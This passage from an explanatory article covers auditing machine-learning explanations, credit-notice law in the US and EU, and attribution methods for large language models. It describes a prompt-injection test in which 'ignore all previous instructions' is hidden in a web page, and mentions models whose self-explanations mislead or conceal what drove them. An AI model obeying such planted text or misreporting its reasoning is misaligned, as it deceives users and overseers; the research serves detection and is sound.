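where $c_0$ and $c_1$ are fixed constants. For small $\varepsilon$ the exponent is close to 1, so the number of decisions needed grows roughly as $1/\lambda$. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also describe a procedure that succeeds with a number of decisions that grows at about this rate. It splits the data in two and checks the explanations in one half against the decisions in the other. Auditing is therefore feasible when the regions are large.

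### Three spheres

An accurate explanation may have to cover a tiny region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg imagine data spread evenly over three spheres with the same centre and nearly the same radius. The model outputs +1 on the inner and outer spheres and −1 on the middle one. The explanation must consist of a linear rule and a ball around a point on the outer sphere. The rule divides the ball with a flat boundary.

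A flat boundary can separate the outer sphere from the middle one only where both are nearly flat, so a large ball leads to errors. A small ball avoids them but contains little data. With $d$ features, either the rule is wrong for at least a sixth of the data in the ball, or the ball contains at most $3^{1-d}$ of all the data:

| Features | Largest share of the data in the ball | Random samples needed to expect one in the ball |
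|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/3 | 3 |
| 5 | 1/81 | 81 |
| 10 | 1/19,683 | 19,683 |
| 20 | 1/1,162,261,467 | 1,162,261,467 |

With 20 features, an auditor needs more than a billion samples to expect to find even one that could test the explanation, and one sample isn't enough to establish an error rate.

The example depends on the form of the explanation. The model's output depends only on the distance from the centre, so a rule about that distance could describe the whole model exactly. The example is also designed so that the gaps between the spheres shrink as the number of features grows. Real credit data may be easier to audit, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that outsiders can audit Anchors on tables with few features. They expect tiny regions for images, but they infer this from how published explanations look and did not measure any regions.

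The general theorem assumes that at least one feature varies continuously, that $\varepsilon$ is below 1/48, that $\gamma$ is below 1/3 and that $\lambda$ is smaller than the square of the margin for the estimated share. It is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that every lender's explanations are hard to check. Users with enough data can check explanations that cover large regions by using Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's own procedure, even though the two researchers write that groups of users can never guarantee that a model deserves trust.

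SHAP's scores don't come with a region or a rule, so the theorem doesn't cover them, but that doesn't make them easier to check. Someone who knows the average output can confirm that the scores add up to the right total, though many false lists of scores have the same total. In the toy model, scores of 0.7, 0 and 0 have the same sum as the true Shapley values of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2.

Passing the audit is only a minimum requirement, because an accurate explanation can still mislead. The first lender, whose model infers ethnicity from postcodes, could truthfully explain that it refuses applicants from low-scoring postcodes without mentioning ethnicity.

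### Auditors who can choose their queries

An auditor who can submit invented applications doesn't have to wait for the right people to apply. She can make up applicants who fit the lender's description and see what the model decides. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, give a bound for checking the precision of an Anchors rule this way. If the true precision is $\tau$ and the auditor's estimate from $n$ applicants is $\hat\tau$, then

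$$\Pr\bigl(|\tau - \hat\tau| \ge \Delta\bigr) \le 2e^{-2\Delta^2 n} .$$

To get within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, an outsider needs 738 invented applicants, however rare such people are in real life. But she needs to know enough about real applicants to make the invented ones representative.

Bordt and colleagues argue that an auditor who can query the model should ignore the lender's explanations and test the model directly. To check whether changing an applicant's recorded sex ever changes the decision, for example, she can submit pairs of applications that differ only in sex. If the decisions differ for 5% of such pairs, a random sample of 59 pairs has a 95% chance of including at least one where they differ. This is far less work than verifying an Anchors rule to the same margin, and Yadav and colleagues recommend such direct tests when the lender may be lying about its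 explanations.

But honest explanations can make an audit much faster. Suppose the auditor knows that the model approves anyone whose weighted sum of features exceeds a threshold, and the lender must supply the closest possible applicant who would get the opposite decision. This applicant differs from the original in each feature in proportion to that feature's weight. If income has five times the weight of age and sex has no weight, they will differ five times as much in income as in age, and not at all in sex. A single explanation therefore shows whether the model uses sex.

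For decision trees, Yadav and colleagues assumed that the lender reveals every condition the tree checks to reach its decision. On a credit dataset, an auditor needed an average of 54 queries to detect that a large tree used applicants' sex, compared with 905 for random testing. On income data, typical Anchors rules more than halved the number of queries needed to estimate a linear model's weights to the same accuracy, though Anchors rules can be useless in the worst case.

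An audit by queries is useful only if the auditor queries the model that decides real applications. Yadav and colleagues suggest that the lender give the model to a trusted third party, who would answer the queries. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also see giving the auditor more access as the only way forward, though they don't specify what kind. With the source code and training data, an auditor could check that the lender had run a standard explanation method with sensible settings. Bordt and colleagues point out that she still couldn't call the lender's choice among several sensible methods wrong.

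### What US lenders must disclose

American law doesn't give a refused applicant access to the model, but it does require the lender to describe accurately the factors it considered. Shanklin and colleagues point out that the official interpretation of Regulation B also forbids the lender to leave out any principal reason for the refusal. According to a copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile, a lender that uses a sample form can't satisfy the rule by ticking a reason it didn't use.

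Lenders still have room to choose. They need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and no single method of picking the reasons is compulsory. The official interpretation gives two examples. A lender may name the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people at or just above the pass mark, or furthest below the average for all applicants. The two can give different answers:

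| | Points for income | Points for credit history |
|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 20 | 30 |
| Average at or just above the pass mark | 28 | 32 |
| Average of all applicants | 25 | 40 |

Income is the main reason under the first method, with a shortfall of 8 points compared with 2 for credit history. Credit history is the main reason under the second, with a shortfall of 10 points compared with 5 for income. The lender could lawfully use either method, and an applicant who saw only the result wouldn't know which it had used.

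The *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), issued by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, explains how the duty applies to complex algorithms. Shanklin and colleagues summarise its position: lenders owe applicants accurate reasons however complex the model. The agency withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025, along with a 2023 circular on the sample forms, according to CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* reports that the agency withdrew 67 documents that day and said the step was not necessarily final. According to Mondaq's *CFPB Withdraws Dozens of Guidance Documents as Part of Deregulatory Push*, the agency wanted to cut unwarranted compliance costs, reduce overlap with other agencies and remove guidance that went beyond the law.

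The withdrawal did not change the statute, Regulation B or its official interpretation. A lender that uses a neural network still has to give accurate reasons, but no current CFPB guidance specifically addresses such models.

### A notice that omits the most useful correction

In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), Nair, Feng and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose the reasons a lender gives for refusing credit. They start with a model that predicts the probability of default, $p$, and compare the refused applicant with a reference applicant whom the lender would approve. They work with the log-odds of default, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, because models often have a simpler form on that scale. They use Shapley values, with the approved applicant as the baseline, to divide the difference in log-odds among the features. The lender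 names the features with the largest shares. Nair and colleagues rejected LIME because the two applicants may be too far apart for one linear formula to fit the model between them.

Requiring an approved reference limits the lender's choice of baseline. An earlier section used three baselines to explain the refusal of an applicant from postcode D. With one of them, a poorer neighbour, the postcode did not appear in the explanation. The Wells Fargo procedure rules out this baseline because the neighbour would also have been refused.

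Many possible references remain. Nair and colleagues describe a common practice of using the best or nearly the best value of every feature, but suggest medians might be more reasonable. They also consider the closest point at which the applicant would be approved, which would show her the smallest change she needs. But that point differs for every applicant, which makes the method harder to explain to customers, and its position depends on a boundary estimated from data. Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference close to the boundary because a notice should show where the application fell short of the approval standard. The first method in the official interpretation supports this, since it compares the applicant with people who only just passed.

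A suitable reference doesn't settle how to treat features that interact. Shanklin and colleagues give an example with four problems in an applicant's record. A short credit history and high utilisation (using most of one's available credit) together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Delinquency, meaning late payments, adds 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The first two problems share their joint effect equally, as $z_2$ and $z_3$ did in the toy model:

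| Problem | Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if corrected alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would therefore list delinquency and inquiries. Suppose the applicant's log-odds are 3.5 above the lender's limit. Correcting her utilisation alone would get her the loan, but correcting either listed problem alone would not. If the utilisation figure were a mistake in her credit file, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

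Ranking features by the effect of correcting each one alone also has a flaw. If the lender adds the penalty of 4 when either or both problems are present, an applicant with both gains nothing by correcting just one, so both problems score zero, although together they add more than delinquency does. Shanklin and colleagues argue that a lender using Shapley values should have to justify why dividing joint effects among features matters more than pointing applicants to the corrections that would help them most, but they don't propose a replacement rule.

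A fidelity score might not reveal the omission. Shanklin and colleagues prove that choosing the features with the largest Shapley values is equivalent to choosing the notice that scores highest on a version of faithfulness correlation. A lender that chose features this way and tested its notices with that measure would therefore always find that they had the highest possible score.

The lender also decides how to group related fields into reasons an applicant can understand, and the grouping can change the ranking, as merging image patches did earlier. Suppose a penalty of 6 applies only when an applicant has a high balance, a low credit limit and a recent missed payment. Scored separately, each of the three gets 2, and inquiries rank first with 2.5. If the lender combines balance and limit into "revolving credit", that group and the missed payment get 3 each, and inquiries rank last. *Conditional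 Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) adds that a high score for revolving credit doesn't show whether the notice should mention the balance, the limit or the utilisation. Scores that add up correctly also don't show that the lender chose a suitable reference applicant.

Several companies sell other tools for producing these notices, but Shanklin and colleagues found less detail about how those tools work. They cite a 2023 study by the research organisation FinRegLab, with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess, that tested such tools using different criteria for judging the reasons.

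### Rights to an explanation in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Its preamble also mentions a right to an explanation of a decision, but the preamble isn't binding in the way the articles are. Bordt and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the GDPR created no general right to an explanation and that the Court of Justice would have to decide how much the existing wording required.

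In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-203/22, in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer in Austria a contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that people in this position can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. It also accepted that telling someone how far different data would have changed the result could be a sufficiently clear explanation. Such a statement is easier to verify than a list of scores, because anyone who can query the model can enter the different data and compare the results.

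The draft AI Act that Bordt and colleagues analysed required high-risk systems to be transparent to the organisations using them, not to the people they make decisions about. The final Act added Article 86, which lets people seriously affected by certain high-risk systems ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Like the American rules, Article 86 doesn't give them the model to check the explanation against. Under the 2025 judgment, a company that claims its method is a trade secret must disclose the protected information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The authority or court may be able to compare the explanation with the method even when the applicant cannot.

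## What changes when the model is a large language model?

A large language model may receive a prompt of thousands of words, and it returns text instead of a score. Perturbation methods work by tracking a number, so researchers usually record the model's answer to the full prompt. They then remove words, sentences or retrieved documents from the prompt and measure how the probability of that answer changes.

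The model writes an answer one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), and the probability of the answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If $R$ is the answer, with tokens $r_1, r_2, \dots$, $Q$ is the question and $C_v$ is what remains of the supporting text, the tracked output is

$$f(v) = p(R \mid C_v, Q) = \prod_i p(r_i \mid C_v, Q, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1}) .$$

Each altered prompt needs only one query if the service reports token probabilities, but if it returns only text, the investigator has to send the same prompt repeatedly and count how often each answer appears. Estimating a probability of about 0.8 to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 246 answers to each altered prompt.

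### Which sentences led to the answer?

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) adapted LIME's approach to this setting. It deletes random sets of sentences, giving each sentence an even chance of staying, and fits a weighted sum to the log-odds of the original answer. In one example, a model answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences, and ContextCite needed only 32 altered prompts. Ordinary regression would need at least 99 to find 98 weights and an intercept, but ContextCite uses Lasso, which works well with fewer when only a few sentences matter. In this example two sentences mattered, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each.

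The method uses log-odds because a probability can't go below 0 or above 1, while a weighted sum can. This choice also affects which features interact. In the toy model, $z_1$ always adds 0.3 to the output. If that output is a probability, raising it from 0.1 to 0.4 adds 1.79 to the log-odds, but raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 adds only 1.39, so $z_1$ interacts with the other two features on the log-odds scale.

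Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on question answering and news summaries with two small open models. They removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the probability of the original statement fell. With 32 queries, ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives, which included removing one sentence at a time and reading the model's attention weights. Attention weights did nearly as well on one model but poorly on the other. These tests delete sentences, as ContextCite does, so they share any errors that deletion causes.

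A test with planted instructions is more convincing because we know the right answer. An attacker can hide a sentence such as "ignore all previous instructions" in a web page that a model will read. ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

ContextCite looks for the sentences that caused a model to make a statement, and those sentences may not support the statement. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, ContextCite should find the sentence it misread, while a search for supporting evidence might find nothing.

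### Interactions among hundreds of words

A single score per feature works badly when words change one another's meaning. In "Her acting never fails to impress", "never" and "fails" express praise only together. Earlier methods for scoring interactions check every group up to a chosen size, which becomes impractical beyond about 20 features. With 100 features, there are about 75 million groups of five.

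Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, avoid this search by assuming that few interactions matter. They write the model's output as a sum with one term for every set $T$ of features:

$$f(S) = \sum_T (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, F(T) ,$$

where $S$ is the set of features still present. The toy model has only five nonzero terms out of eight: 0.35 for the empty set, −0.15 for $z_1$, −0.1 each for $z_2$ and $z_3$, and 0.1 for $z_2$ and $z_3$ together. At (1,1,1) the signs make every term positive, and they add up to 0.8.

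SPEX chooses its altered prompts so that the terms fall into groups, most with no more than one large term. It then repeats the queries with certain features switched between present and absent. Whether a switch changes a term's sign depends on which features the term contains, so the pattern of signs identifies those features, much as an error-correcting code recovers a message from a noisy signal.

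This still takes about 20,000 queries for 100 features. The number grows slowly as features are added, so 1,000 features need only about 30,000. But explaining one answer to a 5,000-word prompt divided into 100 parts would mean processing about 100 million words, counting the masks that replace missing words.

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of queries about tenfold with *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a group of words has a large interaction, smaller groups within it usually do too. Decision trees are good at finding this pattern because they add one feature at a time. ProxySPEX therefore trains a set of trees to predict the language model's outputs on masked prompts, then calculates the interactions from the trees without further queries.

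| Method | What it scores | Size of input | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | Single sentences | 98 sentences | 32 |
| SPEX | Features and interactions | 100 features | About 20,000 |
| ProxySPEX | Features and interactions | 100 features | About 2,000 |

On four datasets, ProxySPEX reproduced the model's outputs on masked inputs about 15% to 25% more faithfully than a weighted sum fitted with Lasso. Butler and colleagues also report that SHAP can have an $R^2$ below zero on such tests, meaning it predicts worse than always guessing the average. This is partly because the test removes about half the features at a time, while SHAP's kernel gives most weight to inputs that are nearly complete or nearly empty.

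The trees do less well when an interaction has no smaller parts to build on. The fraud check from earlier, which flags an order when exactly one address is abroad, has a term for the pair but none for either address alone. Among hundreds of features, nothing would lead a tree to split on either address first. Interactions are also hard for people to read, as both groups of researchers acknowledge, and ProxySPEX needed about 200 terms to match the accuracy of its full set of trees.

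Kang and colleagues also compared SPEX's results with human annotations on questions that require facts from several documents. For one input of 128 sentences, the top three-way interaction was exactly the three sentences people had marked as necessary. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that such annotations list the facts but don't record how they combine. The annotations also show what a person would need to answer the question, which may differ from what the model used.

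In another experiment, GPT-4o mini was given a puzzle in which a runaway trolley is heading away from five people. Asked whether "You should not pull the lever" was true, it wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error to the two appearances of "trolley". SPEX found that the combination of both appearances with "pulling" and "lever" pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model had overfitted to the famous version of the puzzle, in which the trolley is heading towards the people. Rewording the puzzle without those words would test this.

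### When removing the evidence changes nothing

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable*, a position paper with no experiments of its own, that perturbation is an unreliable way to judge the faithfulness of explanations that language models give of themselves. Most of their objections would apply equally to ContextCite or SPEX.

A large language model may answer from what it learned in training. Suppose a prompt contains an article about France and asks for the country's capital. Deleting the sentence that names Paris will hardly change the answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that models may keep predicting a review's sentiment even after every word that expresses it is removed.

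Cohen-Wang and colleagues consider a score near zero correct when the model relied on its training. But the score would also be near zero if the model had used the sentence and would have given the same answer from its training without it. This doesn't make the score wrong, but it means a low score doesn't prove that the model ignored the sentence. An investigator can learn more by changing "Paris" to "Lyon" in the sentence. If the answer becomes "Lyon", the model follows the text, at least when the text conflicts with what it learned.

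### Refusals, commas and repeated runs

Altering a prompt can also change whether the model answers or which task it performs. Suppose a prompt about a drug dose begins by stating that the user is a doctor. Without that sentence the model may refuse to answer, so the sentence gets a high score even though it has no bearing on the correct dose. Deleting "not" from "do not translate this passage" changes the task. In both cases the score correctly measures an effect on the output, but a reader could mistake it for evidence about the answer's content. Reading some of the model's responses to the altered prompts would reveal the difference.

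Herrewijnen and colleagues add that removing a comma can unexpectedly change a model's output, so a fall in probability after a deletion may have little to do with the deleted words' meaning. Deleting whole sentences leaves more natural text than masking single words, and averaging over many random deletions reduces the effect of accidental changes in format. An investigator can also add a few irrelevant sentences and check their scores. However, if a comma consistently changes the output, a high score for it is accurate, even if it seems an odd reason.

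Language models can also give different outputs to the same prompt. Measuring the probability of a fixed answer avoids the randomness of sampling tokens, though a hosted model's probabilities may still vary between runs. Repeating the unaltered prompt shows how much they vary. Herrewijnen and colleagues also object that removal tests assume each part of the input contributes independently. This is a fair criticism of explanations that use a weighted sum, but SPEX and ProxySPEX don't make that assumption.

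### Scoring a free-form answer

A language model assigns a probability to one exact wording of an answer, but the same information can be worded in many ways. If removing a sentence from the input makes the model write "in 1969" instead of "1969", the probability of the original wording falls although the answer is the same. Small changes in token probabilities also compound in long answers. An answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.90, has a probability of about 0.000027. If each token's probability drops to 0.89, the whole answer becomes about a third as likely.

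For generated text, SPEX averages the log-probability over the tokens, which makes answers of different lengths easier to compare, but the score still depends on the exact wording. Researchers can instead use another model to compare the meaning of the old and new answers, but the explanation then depends on how that model measures similarity.

ContextCite can explain one statement at a time, holding fixed everything the model wrote before it. This can hide the statement's dependence on a source. Suppose the model writes that a company lost 3 million, and then that the loss forced it to close a factory. When ContextCite explains the second statement, the first is still there, so removing the source sentence that reported the loss may have little effect.

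### Asking the model for its reasons

A language model can explain its own answer, which takes one extra response instead of thousands of queries. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such explanations help predict what the model will do in similar cases. They asked 18 models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and collected each model's answer and explanation. They then chose a similar case from the same dataset, differing in at most two features. Five other language models predicted the original model's answer to the new case, once without seeing its explanation and once with it.

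The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieved:

$$\frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}} ,$$

where $A$ is the accuracy of the predictions. If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, the result is 30%. Across 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, the 18 models scored between 11.0% and 36.5%. The average was 42.8% for questions about diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas.

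About 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the new case wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and gave a principle of not taking active measures as its reason. When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men.

Some answers were unpredictable because the models were inconsistent. Mayne and colleagues estimated that even a perfect predictor would have scored only 77.8% for Qwen3-32B. The actual score was 35.6%, so inconsistency accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

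Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that a model can report how it reached an answer, because it produces the explanation by the same process as the answer and has no record of that process to consult. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. Self-explanations did better for all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which Mayne and colleagues interpret as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. But the other models' explanations achieved 88% to 95% of the same gain, so most of the benefit came from having a sensible reason for the answer, whichever model wrote it. The remaining advantage could also arise without introspection. For example, a model that generally gives age a lot of weight may mention age whenever it writes about patients.

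The main experiments don't compare self-explanations with LIME or SHAP, so they can't show which is more useful. They also used short descriptions with two possible answers. In that setting, anyone with access to the model could submit the new case and see the answer. There was also no obvious reason for these models' explanations to be misleading, as there was for the model described earlier that had learned to conceal its guess about the user's gender.

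Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating self-explanations as arguments for a person to weigh, or using language models to put more technical explanations into plain words. They accept that it isn't safe to act on an unfaithful explanation.

### Models trained to be explained

The company Guide Labs instead trains a language model so that explanations of it will be reliable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for a faithful attribution. Agreement requires the scores to predict, within a set tolerance, the effect of changing the input. Validity requires the change to be of a kind included in the model's training. The paper argues that SHAP and occlusion fail the validity condition because they replace words with values the model was never trained to treat as missing.

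The objection that perturbed inputs are unlike those the model has seen is stronger against masking words than against ContextCite's deletions. A model has probably never seen a row of zeros in place of a word, but an article with one sentence missing is still an ordinary article, and a search system often retrieves one document fewer.

Guide Labs' model, Steerling-8B, is trained to restore words hidden behind a mask symbol. The hidden share varies from none of the text to all of it, so prompts with masked words resemble its training data. To score the words of a prompt, Madsen and colleagues use integrated gradients, which moves gradually from the mask to the real word. Training included only masks and real words, not the blends in between, although Madsen and colleagues describe those blends as states the model was trained on.

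Meeting the validity condition doesn't guarantee agreement either. All eight of the toy model's inputs are valid, yet removing $z_2$, $z_3$ or both lowers the output by 0.4 each time. An explanation that gives each feature one score, and adds the scores when both are removed, can't predict all three results. The best compromise gives each feature about 0.27, which is off by 0.13 in every case.

Steerling-8B also explains its outputs through concepts. Just before choosing a token, it represents its internal state as a sum of contributions from labelled concepts, unlabelled concepts and a remainder. A token's score is the exact sum of their effects, so the explanation matches the model's computation at this step. The labels come from a library of more than 33,000 concepts that Guide Labs built from the model's training text. But the sum doesn't show how the model derived the concepts from the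 prompt, and a concept labelled "sports" might also carry information about gender. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

The company reports that the model's average benchmark performance was within about 10% of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In its experiments on models of different sizes, the penalty for adding the concepts didn't grow with model size, while measures of interpretability improved. Those measures assess the concepts, for example how accurately the model predicts them and how much of its output passes through them. They don't test whether the scores for words in a prompt predict what happens when someone removes those words.
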